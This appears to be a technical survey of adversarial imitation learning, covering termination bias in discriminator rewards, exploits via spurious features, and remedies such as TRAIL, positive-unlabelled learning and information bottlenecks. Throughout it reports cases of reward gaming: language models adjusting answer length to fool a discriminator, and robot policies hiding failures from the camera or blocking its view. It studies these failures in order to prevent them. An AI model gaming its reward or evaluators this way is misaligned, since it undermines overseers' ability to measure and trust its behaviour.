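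Kostrikov and colleagues tested this on a simulated Kuka robot arm. In one task the arm had to reach one of three blocks as quickly as possible, and in the other it had to push one block next to another. People wearing virtual-reality headsets provided 600 demonstrations. With −log(1 − D) and no reward for the absorbing state, the policy failed completely, while DAC quickly learned to imitate the demonstrations.

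The comparison may overstate the effect of the absorbing state, because DAC's pseudocode also replaces −log(1 − D) with the AIRL reward. But the same paper reports that the AIRL reward needs the absorbing state too. The discriminator easily recognises an untrained policy and gives it mostly negative AIRL rewards, so the policy tends to end episodes early instead of learning to imitate.

The block example shows how this can happen. If the policy cannot yet score above D = 0.2, its return under the AIRL reward is −13.3 for ten steps, but only −2.94 for knocking the block off the table.

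### Good scores without imitation

Giving zero reward after termination can also make a method look better than it is. If long episodes score well on a task, a policy can do well just by surviving, whatever the discriminator has learned.

Kostrikov and colleagues demonstrated this on the Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends if it gets into a bad pose. They replaced the discriminator with one that always outputs 0.5, so every step earned a reward of 0.693. The policy reached a true score of about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's. It used no demonstrations but outperformed behavioural cloning, which did use them. A researcher who looked only at the score could wrongly conclude that the policy had learned to imitate the expert.

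*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes two small tasks designed to detect the bias. In both, the policy can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or enter a third state that ends the episode. The reward is +1 per step in the first task and −1 per step in the second, so the expert keeps going in the first and stops at once in the second. Two implementations of GAIL matched the expert in the first task but did worse than random in the second. Another implementation had the opposite bias, so testing on only one of the tasks can hide the bias.

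In *Reward Leakage in Imitation Learning* (Dsouza, 2022), the bias was strong enough to replace the demonstrations. Dsouza removed the expert's part of the discriminator's loss, so the network gave nearly the same negative reward to everything. The policy still quickly learned to solve several of the mazes and similar tasks from images, while ordinary GAIL, trained on the expert's images, failed on them. The policy's only useful information came from the environment, which ended the episode when the policy reached the goal. Dsouza calls this reward leakage because the timing of the ending reveals what the true reward would have been.

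The software can also leak information through how it handles the end of an episode. Some reinforcement learning libraries distinguish an episode that ran out of time from one that reached a real ending. When time runs out, they add an estimate of the rewards the policy would have gone on to collect, but they add nothing after a real ending. If the reward is negative, the policy can therefore avoid future penalties only by reaching a real ending.

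Leakage helps only if ending the episode is the right thing to do. In a task with both a goal and deadly lava, Dsouza's altered method learned nothing useful. Dsouza's result is also less clear-cut than the Hopper result, because exactly constant rewards should have worked in theory but didn't, and each comparison used only three random seeds.

One safeguard is to make every episode the same length, so that the policy can't change the number of rewards it collects. Dsouza points to seals, a software project that provides fixed-length versions of common tasks, but notes that it is unclear what the policy should do in the rest of the episode once it reaches the goal.

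### Rewards that can be positive or negative

Jena and colleagues recommend the AIRL reward, which they call neutral because it can be positive or negative. Their argument assumes a perfect discriminator, so the reward is R for the expert's action and −R for any other. Each wrong action in a loop then cancels the reward from a right one, apart from discounting. For a 10-step task, looping earns 8.2R and the expert's route earns 9.6R, and the expert's route earns more at every discount factor. Ending early on a wrong action also earns less than finishing.

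They tested this on five tasks in which the policy moves around a small grid. In Empty and DoorKey, only reaching the goal ends the episode before time runs out. In the other three, the policy can also end the episode early by failing the task. In GoToDoor, the policy has to open the red door, but opening any of the four doors ends the episode. In RedBlueDoors, it has to open the red door before the blue one, and opening the blue one always ends the episode. In DistShift, touching lava ends the episode.

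The table gives the share of test episodes in which the policy completed the task. "Constant" means a fixed reward of log 0.5 = −0.693 for every step.

| Task | −log(1 − D) | log D | Constant | DAC | log D − log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 3% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DoorKey | 0% | 100% | 25% | 83% | 100% |
| GoToDoor | 0% | 93% | 38% | 26% | 97% |
| RedBlueDoors | 0% | 83% | 0% | 70% | 91% |
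| DistShift | 0% | 85% | 65% | 76% | 97% |

Policies trained with GAIL's reward almost never finished, and their episodes ran to the time limit. Policies trained with the constant reward solved Empty without any demonstrations. They also had partial success in GoToDoor, which Jena and colleagues attribute to the policy going to the nearest door, which is red a quarter of the time.

DAC's weakness is that every ending leads to the same absorbing state. In the 10-step example, about 90% of the return comes after the episode ends. If the policy opens the wrong door, it loses some reward on the final step but still collects the rest. Jena and colleagues used their own version of DAC with a different reinforcement learning algorithm, so the original might have done better.

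Policies trained with the AIRL reward did best, but they still failed in 3% of episodes in GoToDoor and DistShift and 9% in RedBlueDoors. Their lead over those trained with log D is uncertain because each figure comes from 60 test episodes across three training runs. The gaps of 4 and 8 percentage points could easily be chance, but the 12-point gap in DistShift is better supported.

A larger problem is that the argument relies on a discriminator that rewards every expert action, however badly the policy is doing overall. In real training, the average AIRL reward depends on how easily the discriminator recognises the policy. *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation* (2025) describes simulated cars whose average reward is negative because the discriminator usually classifies the policy's driving correctly. Crashing or leaving the road ends the episode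 and with it the penalties, so a better discriminator weakens the incentive to avoid a crash. If the average D is 0.3, the total penalty for driving on indefinitely is about 85, and if a stronger discriminator lowers D to 0.1, the penalty rises to about 220.

The proposed remedy shifts all the rewards in each training round so that their average equals a target the designers choose. This stops the incentive to survive from depending on the discriminator's accuracy. It also means that the designers set the value of survival instead of deriving it from the demonstrations.

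Robot manipulation may need the opposite shift. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) notes that positive rewards can keep a robot from ever completing its task. It describes how an earlier imitation method, CSIL, makes every reward negative by subtracting the largest possible reward. This works well if success is the only way to end the episode, but a robot that can also end it by dropping the object has an incentive to drop it.

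### Very large rewards near D = 1

GAIL's reward also grows steeply as D approaches 1. At D = 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 it is 2.303, 4.605 and 6.908, so it rises by 2.303 each time 1 − D shrinks tenfold. Even an accurate discriminator can therefore produce very large rewards for expert behaviour that the policy has barely begun to learn.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Gradient Explosion in Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, argue that this can make training collapse. The problem affects deterministic policies, which always choose the same action in a given state. If that action differs at all from the expert's, the policy never produces the expert's state-action pair, so for that pair the ideal D is 1 and GAIL's reward is infinite. Wang and colleagues prove that the gradients used to update such a policy can then grow without limit. A policy that chooses actions at random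 from a distribution of fixed width gives the expert's action some probability, which keeps the gradients bounded.

One experiment trained three kinds of deterministic policy and two kinds of random policy on three simulated robots, with 11 runs of each. More than 36% of the deterministic runs failed. All the random policies learned successfully, but they needed about ten times as much data and tended to reach lower scores than the best deterministic ones.

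It isn't clear whether the failed policies had also gamed the reward. In several deterministic runs, the discriminator's output came very close to 1 while the true score was near zero. The paper describes this in one place as the output for the expert's demonstrations and in another as the output for the policy's behaviour. It would be a clear case of gaming if the output was for the policy's behaviour, but if it was for the demonstrations, it would only mean that the discriminator could recognise them easily.

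The proposed remedy, CREDO, limits the reward to 5, which GAIL's formula reaches at D = 0.993. The main text describes this as clipping the reward, but in the pseudocode, the discriminator's training skips any expert sample whose reward is above the limit, and the policy's reward has no cap. CREDO made failures much rarer for the deterministic method it was tested on and kept most of the advantage in data efficiency.

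A limit of 5 does little to prevent gaming, even as a true cap on the policy's reward. An exploit can still earn seven times the reward for faithful imitation, and the reward at D = 0.99 is unchanged. A lower cap would limit exploits more, but it would also hide differences between expert behaviours that the policy still has to learn.

Wang and colleagues also argue that the AIRL reward is more stable because it exceeds any given limit over a narrower range of D. But at a limit of 5, that range starts at 0.99331 instead of 0.99326. A difference this small can hardly explain much of any gain in stability.

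### A search for a better formula

The common formulas come from mathematical measures of the distance between distributions. In October 2025, Chirra and colleagues searched for one that simply works well in practice. They started with four known formulas and asked a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to combine pairs of them into new ones, written as short programs. They trained policies on each candidate and kept the formulas whose policies behaved most like the expert. After ten rounds and 200 candidates, which took three hours on a simplified version of the video game Space Invaders, the best formula was

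r = 0.5 · σ(x) · (tanh(x) + 1), where x = log D − log(1 − D)

Here σ is the same function as in GAD's loss, so σ(x) is simply D. The reward lies between 0 and 1:

| D | GAIL's reward | Discovered reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.001 |
| 0.2 | 0.223 | 0.012 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.250 |
| 0.9 | 2.303 | 0.889 |
| 0.99 | 4.605 | 0.990 |

Chirra and colleagues attribute the discovered formula's success partly to its upper limit and partly to how little reward it gives for poor behaviour. At x = −2, which they associate with nearly random policies, GAIL gives 18% of the reward it gives for faithful imitation, while the discovered formula gives less than 1%. Two simpler formulas with the same limits but higher rewards for poor behaviour did worse, which supports the second explanation.

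In Space Invaders, the new formula brought the policy's behaviour 20% closer to the expert's than GAIL did, the best of the four starting formulas, and raised the score by 12.5%. It also did better than all four in two other games that weren't used in the search. On five simulated robot tasks it had the best average score, but the AIRL reward had a slightly higher median and did clearly better on one, a reaching task.

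The discovered formula's advantage over GAIL depended on how the researchers restricted the discriminator. With spectral normalisation, the formula scored 0.80 across the three games and GAIL scored 0.32, on a scale where 1 is the expert's score. Without any restriction, GAIL scored slightly higher, at 0.85 to the formula's 0.80.

Reward bias probably explains part of the results in the games. Chirra and colleagues fixed every robot episode at 1,000 steps, but let the games end early because fixed lengths made performance much worse. They suggest that the AIRL reward and log D did poorly in the games because mostly negative rewards led policies to end episodes early. Another formula, √(ρ_E/ρ_π) − 1, is also negative whenever the policy produces a pair more often than the expert. It scored about zero in the two games where they tried it, but between 0.82 and 1.49 on the robots, where it beat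 the discovered formula twice. This suggests that the sign of the reward mattered more in the games than its exact shape.

The discovered formula has no theoretical guarantee, and it still favours long episodes because it is never negative. In the block example, it makes hovering much less attractive. Hovering at D = 0.2 earns 1.18, compared with 2.39 for the expert-like run, and would earn more than that run only if D were above about 0.25. But a policy that loops forever, with D = 0.5 on every second step and 0 on the others, would earn 12.6.

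## What happens when the discriminator judges by irrelevant features?

A discriminator can separate the expert's data from the policy's by any property that differs between them, including irrelevant ones such as the lighting, a camera's tint, or the length and formatting of an answer. If the policy can change such a feature, it can game the reward by copying the expert's version without getting better at the task. If it can't, everything it does earns a low reward and learning stalls.

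### Why the problem grows as the policy improves

An untrained policy differs from the expert in ways that matter for the task, and these differences are usually the easiest to detect. They shrink as the policy improves, while an irrelevant difference, such as lighting, stays the same.

Example:

An expert lifts a block in 90% of its recordings. The discriminator can judge whether a recording came from the expert or the policy by the outcome or by a colour tint, which gives the right answer 75% of the time. While the policy lifts the block in 10% of its attempts, judging by the outcome is right 90% of the time. Once the policy succeeds in 80% of its attempts, judging by the outcome is right only 55% of the time, so the tint is the better clue.

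In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) described this effect in robots that learn from camera images. They suggest it may be worse for robots than for image generators, because a robot can't control the brightness of the room or where the objects start.

GAIL's theory doesn't cover the case where the state includes a feature that the policy can't change and that differs from the demonstrations. In that case, no policy can match the expert's occupancy measure, so the ideal discriminator never settles at 0.5.

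### Stalled learning and copied features

Example:

A robot has to lift a block. The room is bright in 99.9% of the expert's frames and dim in 99.9% of the policy's, and the light has no effect on how well either of them lifts. For the policy's dim frames, an ideal discriminator gives these rewards:

| Movement | Expert | Policy | GAIL's reward without lighting | GAIL's reward with lighting | log D with lighting |
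|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifts the block | 90% | 60% | 0.916 | 0.0015 | −6.50 |
| Drops the block | 10% | 40% | 0.223 | 0.00025 | −8.29 |

When the discriminator's input includes the lighting, GAIL's reward is close to zero for both movements, and the advantage of lifting falls from 0.693 to about 0.001. Under log D, lifting still earns 1.79 more than dropping, but only if the discriminator is ideal. A real discriminator that already separates the data by lighting has a loss near zero, so it gets very little further training in telling a lift from a drop.

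Now suppose the robot can reach the light switch. Dropping the block with the light on earns 5.52 under GAIL's reward, while lifting it in the dark earns 0.0015, so the policy will learn to switch on the light long before it learns to lift the block.

Once the policy always works with the light on, retraining the discriminator removes this reward, and dropping the block earns 0.223 again. Copying a feature does more lasting damage if the discriminator is frozen, if many such features remain to copy, or if the copying itself harms performance on the task, as when a model pads a short correct answer to reach the expert's usual length.

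Language models control the length and format of their answers, so copying is the more likely outcome for them. Wiliński and colleagues tested a frozen discriminator that received only an answer's length and topics, and the policy exploited it by adjusting the length of its answers. The discriminator then scored a random demonstration above a random policy answer less than 10% of the time. The figure would have been 50% if the policy had matched the demonstrations on these features, so the policy had gone well beyond matching them.

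Żołna and colleagues tested what happens when a discriminator finds a perfect spurious feature. They replaced the discriminator with an oracle that gave a reward of 1 for every expert frame and 0 for every policy frame. The policy could still learn something, because its reinforcement learning algorithm also trained on the stored demonstrations and their rewards. On a simple lifting task, it earned about half the true reward of their own method. With two irrelevant blocks on the table, it averaged less than 5 out of a possible 200.

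### Training the discriminator to ignore what it shouldn't use

TRAIL, a method proposed by Żołna and colleagues, requires two extra sets of observations, one from the expert and one from the policy. The designers choose these sets so that only spurious features can distinguish one from the other. The first few frames of each episode work well because neither the expert nor the policy has done anything yet.

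The discriminator trains on the ordinary data as usual. If it also classifies at least half of the extra observations correctly, TRAIL reverses the loss on them:

L_TRAIL = L(ordinary samples) − 1[accuracy ≥ ½] · L(extra samples)

L is the cross-entropy loss, and the bracket equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Subtracting the loss rewards the discriminator for misclassifying the extra samples, so it unlearns whatever features it was using to separate them. The designers don't have to list the spurious features in advance.

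TRAIL also ends an episode early if the discriminator's score stays above the episode's median for ten steps in a row. Successful behaviour then rarely appears among the samples labelled 0, so the discriminator can keep classifying success as typical of the expert. Żołna and colleagues added this early stopping to one of their GAIL baselines to isolate the effect of the extra samples.

"Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning" tested TRAIL and GAIL on simulated robot arms, with 100 human demonstrations per task and images as the discriminator's main input. TRAIL reached the expert's level on all four main tasks. GAIL with early stopping did worse on each and failed completely at inserting a block.

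The clearest result comes from adding two irrelevant blocks to the lifting task. The figures are the approximate highest true rewards, out of 200, in the first 12 hours of training. Data augmentation means randomly altering the images, such as by cropping them or changing their brightness.

| Task | Augmentation | GAIL with early stopping | TRAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting | Yes | 165 | 155 |
| Lifting | No | 115 | 165 |
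| Lifting with two extra blocks | Yes | 30 | 180 |
| Lifting with two extra blocks | No | 5 | 10 |

The baseline discriminators had memorised the blocks' starting positions in all 100 demonstrations and classified episodes with any other starting positions as the policy's. Żołna and colleagues confirmed this by starting the policy's training episodes from the same positions as the demonstrations, after which GAIL with early stopping did much better. They also tested 25 held-out demonstrations. GAIL's discriminator scored these below 0.5, classifying them as the policy's, but scored the training demonstrations close to 1.

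The bottom row of the table shows that TRAIL also failed without data augmentation, so the extra samples weren't enough by themselves. Spectral normalisation, a general restriction on the discriminator, helped GAIL slightly, but GAIL still failed when the extra blocks were present. The discriminator has to locate blocks to reward lifting, so a restriction that stopped it from memorising their positions could also stop it from locating the block to be lifted.

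TRAIL discards any information that distinguishes the expert's early frames from the agent's. This does little harm if those frames contain no task behaviour, but performance gradually declined when Żołna and colleagues used more than the first 20 frames. Early frames also can't reveal a spurious feature that appears only later, such as a human operator's slight hand tremor while moving an object. Choosing a segment without task behaviour would be even harder for a language model, since the opening words of an answer may already contain part of the solution.

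One drawback of early stopping is that a high-scoring exploit also ends the episode after about ten steps, so the discriminator gets fewer examples of it labelled 0. Stopping episodes according to the true task reward worked clearly better than using the discriminator's score, but that reward isn't available in ordinary imitation. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) later adapted TRAIL to robots that learn only from recorded data, again using the first ten frames of each episode.

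### Successes among the policy's samples

TRAIL keeps the rule that every policy sample gets the label 0. Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, argue that this rule is the deeper problem. They start from two opposite failures of learned rewards:

- Reward delusion occurs when a model trained on states with known rewards overestimates the reward of unfamiliar states, and the policy exploits the error.
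- Discriminator overfitting occurs when GAIL's discriminator separates the policy from the expert by irrelevant features and gives the policy a low reward whatever it does.

Designers usually want the policy to complete the task, not to copy the expert in every detail, so the discriminator should separate successes from failures, with the demonstrations as examples of success. An untrained policy almost always fails, so labelling all its samples 0 is reasonable at first. A competent policy produces both successes and failures, and labelling its successes 0 trains the discriminator to distinguish them from the expert's successes, when the only differences left may be irrelevant to the task.

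Nobody has labelled the successes in the policy's data, but statisticians have methods for learning from positive examples and unlabelled ones. Let η, the class prior, be the share of the policy's samples that are successes. The ideal loss would be

η · (average of −log D over successes) + (1 − η) · (average of −log(1 − D) over failures)

The second average is unknown, because nobody knows which samples are failures. But the policy's data contain a share η of successes and 1 − η of failures, so

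E_policy[−log(1 − D)] = η · (average over successes) + (1 − η) · (average over failures)

Rearranging this gives the missing term as the policy's average minus η times the average over successes. The demonstrations can stand in for the successes. A loss over failures can't be negative, but with a flexible network and limited data the estimate can become negative, so the method puts a floor under it:

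L_PU = −η E_expert[log D] + max(−β, η E_expert[log(1 − D)] − E_policy[log(1 − D)])

The constant β allows the estimate to fall slightly below zero, but it was 0 in all the adversarial experiments. The loss above follows from the paper's general risk estimator. The expanded loss in the 2019 preprint appears to swap the expert and policy averages inside the maximum, but the version Xu and Denil published in 2020 matches the loss above except in scale and sign.

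In this method, the discriminator D estimates the probability that a sample is a success, not that it came from the expert. The policy still trains on the reward −log(1 − D).

With that reward and β = 0, the expression after the comma, which sets the floor, is the policy's average reward minus η times the expert's average reward. If it drops below zero, the algorithm adjusts the discriminator to raise it. For example, if D is 0.9 for the demonstrations and η is 0.5, the expert's reward is 2.303, so training pushes the policy's average reward to at least about 1.151. An ordinary discriminator that had found a perfect spurious feature could leave the policy's average reward at zero.

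However, the floor controls only the average. Xu and Denil point out that how the network happens to generalise determines which of the policy's samples count as successes. The hope is that real successes resemble the demonstrations more closely than failures do.

The derivation also assumes that the policy's successes have the same distribution as the demonstrations. A difference in lighting breaks that assumption. The method is meant for this case, but the derivation doesn't guarantee a good result there, so the evidence has to come from experiments.

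### What goes wrong with a bad class prior

Example:

The expert always succeeds and the policy succeeds half the time, so the correct η is 0.5. The ideal D is then 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If the designers set η to 0.1, the ideal D for a success is only 0.2, and the discriminator classifies everything the policy does as failure. If they set η to 0.9, the floor forces the discriminator to score failures almost as high as successes. When D is 0.9 for successes, training pushes D for failures up to about 0.84.

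Xu and Denil found the same pattern in a lifting task. The discriminator classified everything as failure when η was low and everything as success when η was high. At 0.5, it classified held-out expert demonstrations and held-out failures correctly, and the policy performed best. Setting η too high is the more worrying error for gaming, because it rewards the policy for failures.

The correct η also changes during training. It is near zero for an untrained policy and should rise as the policy improves, but Xu and Denil used a fixed value and chose it by trial, which requires an independent measure of success.

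### How well positive-unlabelled learning worked

The experiments used a simulated two-legged walker and two tasks for a simulated robot arm. The discriminator received only camera images, while the policy received exact measurements of the state. Each method ran five times.

| Task | Expert trajectories | η |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | 50 | 0.25 |
| Lifting a toy banana | 50 | 0.5 |
| Stacking one block on another | 200 | 0.7 |

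All the adversarial methods came close to the expert at walking. In the lifting task, GAIL without data augmentation overfitted from the start and the policy never learned. With heavy augmentation it learned, but the positive-unlabelled version learned much faster and came close to the expert. In the stacking task, GAIL's discriminator began to overfit after about 10 million steps. The new method's peak performance was well above GAIL's but below the best possible.

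Held-out demonstrations show the difference between the discriminators more directly. During training on the lifting task, GAIL's discriminator kept accepting its training demonstrations but increasingly rejected new ones from the same expert. The positive-unlabelled discriminator accepted all the demonstrations in both sets. It also accepted more of the policy's samples as the policy improved, until the share was close to η. The match with η is weaker evidence than it may seem, since the loss pushes the share towards whatever η the designers chose.

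Xu and Denil then used cubes as the irrelevant blocks on the table in the demonstrations, and taller blocks in the policy's environment. The policy couldn't change the blocks' shape, so this tested the stalled case. The positive-unlabelled version again did better than GAIL. But overfitting remained, and performance eventually levelled off and declined in both robot-arm tasks.

The same loss also helped against reward delusion, which is gaming in the ordinary sense. Here Xu and Denil trained a reward model on trajectories with known rewards, and policies learned to exploit it in each task. The walker stayed still in a pose that looked like walking. In the lifting task, the arm dropped the banana while its gripper was out of the camera's view and still got a high predicted reward. In the stacking task, the arm blocked the camera's view of all the objects.

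The remedy was to train a discriminator to recognise states where the reward model is reliable, and to give the policy the predicted reward only where D is above 0.5. The states with known rewards were the positive examples, and the policy's states were unlabelled. This resembles SAIL's support score, except that the discriminator keeps training on the policy's states. In the lifting task, policies trained this way did about as well as policies trained on the true reward. Using the lowest prediction from several reward models helped the walker at first, but its performance soon got worse because none of the models was reliable on unfamiliar states.

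If a program can check the policy's answers, the successful ones can be labelled. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) uses such a check differently, in language models. It gives the discriminator only the model's correct answers as negative examples, so that the discriminator doesn't just learn to tell human answers from obvious errors.

### Limiting how much information the discriminator can use

Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Discriminator Bottleneck*, restrict the amount of information the discriminator can use instead of changing its labels. Their method works as follows:

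1. An encoder network turns each state into a normal distribution over a short list of numbers, 128 in their imitation experiments.
2. The discriminator receives a random draw from that distribution instead of the state itself.
3. A penalty limits how far these distributions can be, on average, from one fixed normal distribution.

The discriminator's loss becomes

L(D) + λ (E[KL(encoding of s ‖ fixed distribution)] − I_c)

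where E averages over equal numbers of expert and policy states. The average KL divergence is an upper bound on how much information the draw contains about the state. I_c is the limit, and the weight λ rises when the divergence exceeds it. Separating two equally common classes perfectly takes 1 bit. With a limit of half a bit, no discriminator can be right more than about 89% of the time. The two sets of encodings must therefore overlap, and the policy can still earn more by becoming more like the expert.

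Peng and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to imitate single recordings of human movement. They set I_c to 0.5 and ran each adversarial method with three random seeds. The table gives the average error in joint angles, in radians. The last column shows policies trained on a reward written by hand for this purpose.

| Skill | GAIL | GAIL with gradient penalty | Bottleneck | Bottleneck with gradient penalty | Handwritten reward |
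|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backflip | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| Cartwheel | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Dance | 1.31 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Run | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Spin kick | 1.07 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

The bottleneck made a large difference on the acrobatic skills but little on running. These recordings contain body positions and no images, so the results are stronger evidence that the bottleneck stabilises training than that it removes spurious features.

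A test with video addresses the question more directly. The humanoid had to use 64-by-64-pixel images to learn to run, and only the policy trained with the bottleneck succeeded. Peng and colleagues also mapped which pixels most influenced the discriminator's output. With the bottleneck, these pixels formed coherent patches around the character, while GAIL's map had less structure. The videos mostly showed synthetic scenes, which contain fewer accidental differences than real footage.

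The method can also make a learned reward easier to reuse. Peng and colleagues added the bottleneck to AIRL and used the learned reward to train new policies in a mirror image of the original maze. In a maze with two inner walls, the bottleneck and a gradient penalty together gave an average return of 156.5, compared with 153.2 for the expert and about zero for AIRL alone. In a simpler maze, AIRL with only a gradient penalty did as well as the combination.

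Because the bottleneck limits how much information the discriminator uses but not which information, the designers don't have to identify irrelevant features. Its main weakness is that the discriminator can still use those features. In the example with the dim room, the lighting identifies the source almost perfectly, so a discriminator limited to half a bit would gain the most accuracy by encoding the lighting. Żołna and colleagues make the same objection to general regularisation, arguing that a stronger restriction can make the problem worse if spurious features are easier to use than relevant ones. Memorised block positions could also pass through the bottleneck, because the encoding only has to indicate whether an arrangement is familiar, however much the encoder memorised to determine that.

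A tight limit also hides real differences from the discriminator. When Peng and colleagues used a large fixed λ, policies learned faster at first but ended up performing worse.

### What a restricted discriminator can miss

Like smoothness constraints, the bottleneck can hide small differences that decide whether a task succeeds. In *Policy Contrastive Imitation Learning*, Huang, Yin and colleagues (2023) give the example of a robot that fails because it misses the exact point at which it should act. The states just before a success and just before a failure can look almost identical.

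Huang and colleagues' own remedy changes what the discriminator learns instead of hiding information from it. An ordinary classifier only has to separate expert samples from policy samples, so its internal representation may place two expert samples further apart than an expert sample and a policy sample. They train the representation so that expert samples lie close to one another and far from the policy's. The policy is then rewarded for similarity to a randomly chosen expert sample. They report better results than earlier methods on simulated control tasks, with ten demonstrations per task. But this objective doesn't exclude spurious features, since a tint shared by all the expert's images would also make their representations similar.

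Designers can also remove the suspect input. Zhu and Wang gave the discriminator in their robot study joint positions from single frames, so lighting couldn't affect it. They note that such a discriminator compares only how often each position occurs, not how the robot moves from one position to the next. An arm putting an object on a plate can pass through the same positions as an arm taking it off, so this discriminator would score them alike.

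It can be hard to tell afterwards which feature a discriminator relied on. In *KlaskTron-IL*, Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026) used GAIL to train a policy in simulation to play Klask, a table game in which each player moves a peg to knock a ball into the other's goal. The policy played badly and mostly drifted towards the centre. When the researchers varied only the distance between the peg and the ball, the discriminator correctly gave higher scores to pegs closer to the ball, but its output ranged only from 0.50 to 0.52.

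The researchers suggest that the discriminator may have distinguished the expert from the policy by speed alone. The expert's commands never exceeded 0.2 metres per second, while the policy gave the maximum command of 1 metre per second on 99.65% of steps. They call the result confounded and don't claim to have found the cause.

Two of their other observations fit this explanation poorly. Speed would identify the source of almost every sample, yet the discriminator was right only 55% to 60% of the time. The policy could also have slowed down to earn more reward, but it didn't. Another possible cause is that the discriminator stopped training whenever it recognised more than 75% of the policy's samples, which may have kept its outputs close to 0.5. Varying speed while holding positions fixed would show whether the discriminator had relied on speed.

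## Does adding a task reward keep the policy from gaming the discriminator?

Adding a task reward deters an exploit only if the exploit lowers the weighted task reward by more than it raises the weighted learned reward. Many exploits reduce the task reward little or not at all, so the protection is partial. Researchers in robotics, animation and driving have mostly combined the two rewards for other reasons, such as helping the policy explore or making its movements look natural.

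### When an exploit still pays

The usual combination is a weighted sum, known as an additive reward:

r = w · r_task + (1 − w) · r_learned

The weight w lies between 0 and 1. At w = 0 the policy is trained only to imitate, and at w = 1 the discriminator has no effect on its training.

Suppose an exploit raises the policy's total learned reward by a and lowers its total task reward by b. The combined return then changes by (1 − w)a − wb, which is positive whenever

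w < a / (a + b)

With a = 2 and b = 1, the threshold is w = 2/3. At w = 0.5, the exploit raises the policy's reward by 0.5, so training will reinforce it. At w = 0.7, the exploit lowers the reward by 0.1.

The threshold also depends on the scale of the two rewards. Multiplying the task reward by 4 raises b to 4 and lowers the threshold to 1/3. A weight of 0.5 can therefore deter an exploit in one system but not in another.

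The designers don't know a in advance, because it depends on which errors the discriminator makes and changes when the discriminator retrains. They can calculate a worst case only if the learned reward is bounded. If it lies between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, an exploit can gain at most 100. To deter every exploit that forfeits a success bonus worth 10, w would have to be at least 100/110, or 0.909. The learned reward would then have a weight of at most 0.091 and would help the policy less. With GAIL's reward, which has no upper limit, no w below 1 deters every exploit.

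### Exploits that the task reward doesn't stop

Many task rewards are sparse, meaning the policy gets them only when it succeeds. A robot that can't yet stack blocks gets zero task reward whether it tries to stack them and fails or performs an exploit. The exploit therefore loses no task reward (b = 0), so the threshold is 1 and the policy gains from the exploit at every weight below 1. The task reward starts to deter the exploit only once the policy sometimes succeeds at the task, and a policy that has settled on the exploit may never start succeeding.

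Even a policy that knows how to succeed may prefer a small learned reward that it can collect many times.

Example:

An exploit gains 0.2 of learned reward per step for 200 steps but loses a success bonus of 10. Without discounting, the learned reward gained is a = 40 and the task reward lost is b = 10, so the exploit increases the combined reward whenever the task reward's weight w is below 0.8. With a discount factor of 0.99 and the bonus on the last step, a is 17.3 and b is only 1.35, so the threshold rises to 0.93.

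Long tasks that give the task reward only at the end are especially vulnerable to a policy gaming the discriminator. A gated reward, which gives the learned reward only when the policy passes the task check, would remove the incentive to collect learned reward instead of completing the task.

A task reward protects only the parts of the true objective that it measures, so even a detailed one can miss some exploits. In the delivery example, the discriminator's only input was whether a parcel was on time, so it couldn't penalise broken parcels. A task reward for punctuality wouldn't penalise them either, but one for intact parcels would.

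### How mixing changes the best policy

The task reward also pulls an honest policy away from the expert.

Example:

An expert takes route A on 80% of trips and route B on 20%. Route B earns 0.5 more task reward, and w is 0.5. With an ideal discriminator and no task reward, the policy would copy the expert's split. With the mixed reward, it takes route A on 56.7% of trips, the point at which both routes earn the same total reward. D is then 0.585 for route A and 0.316 for route B. The GAIL rewards are 0.880 and 0.380, so route A earns 0.5 more GAIL reward, which offsets the extra task reward for route B.

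If the task reward leads the policy to take route B instead of the expert's route, the policy has either improved on the expert or, if the task reward is wrong, abandoned a good example. In both cases the discriminator's output doesn't settle at 0.5, so the discriminator's ability to recognise the policy at the end of training isn't evidence of gaming.

From the task's point of view, the learned reward is also a distortion, because it can change which policy is best. Some added rewards can't do this. The shaping term in AIRL's theory, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), is the standard example, known as potential-based shaping. In an endless episode, if Φ is bounded, its terms cancel:

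Σ γ^t [γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)] = −Φ(s₀)

The total shaping reward depends only on the starting state, which the policy doesn't choose, so shaping changes every policy's return from that state by the same amount.

A discriminator's reward generally doesn't have the form of potential-based shaping. If a robot moves from one place to another in one step and returns in the next, the shaping reward without discounting adds up to zero, because Φ ends at the value it started from. GAIL's reward adds up to 1.386 over the same two steps if D = 0.5 at each. AIRL's reward can be negative, so it might cancel on some round trips, but training doesn't ensure that it cancels on all of them.

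Designers could reduce the weight of the learned reward to zero late in training, which would make the task's best policy optimal again and remove the incentive to game the discriminator. This only makes sense if they want the demonstrations as a temporary aid and not as a lasting model of how to behave.

### Mixing to help exploration

Robotics researchers often use demonstrations to help a policy learn a task, because a policy that moves at random may never find a sparse reward. In *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning for Diverse Visuomotor Skills*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated robot arm on six tasks with 30 human demonstrations each. The task reward changed only when the arm moved from one stage to the next, such as from reaching a block to lifting it. They added GAIL's reward, capped at 10 per step, and gave the two rewards equal weight.

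The mixed reward produced the highest task return on all six tasks, although the task reward alone did about as well at lifting a single block. On the stacking task, weights between 0.3 and 0.7 all worked well.

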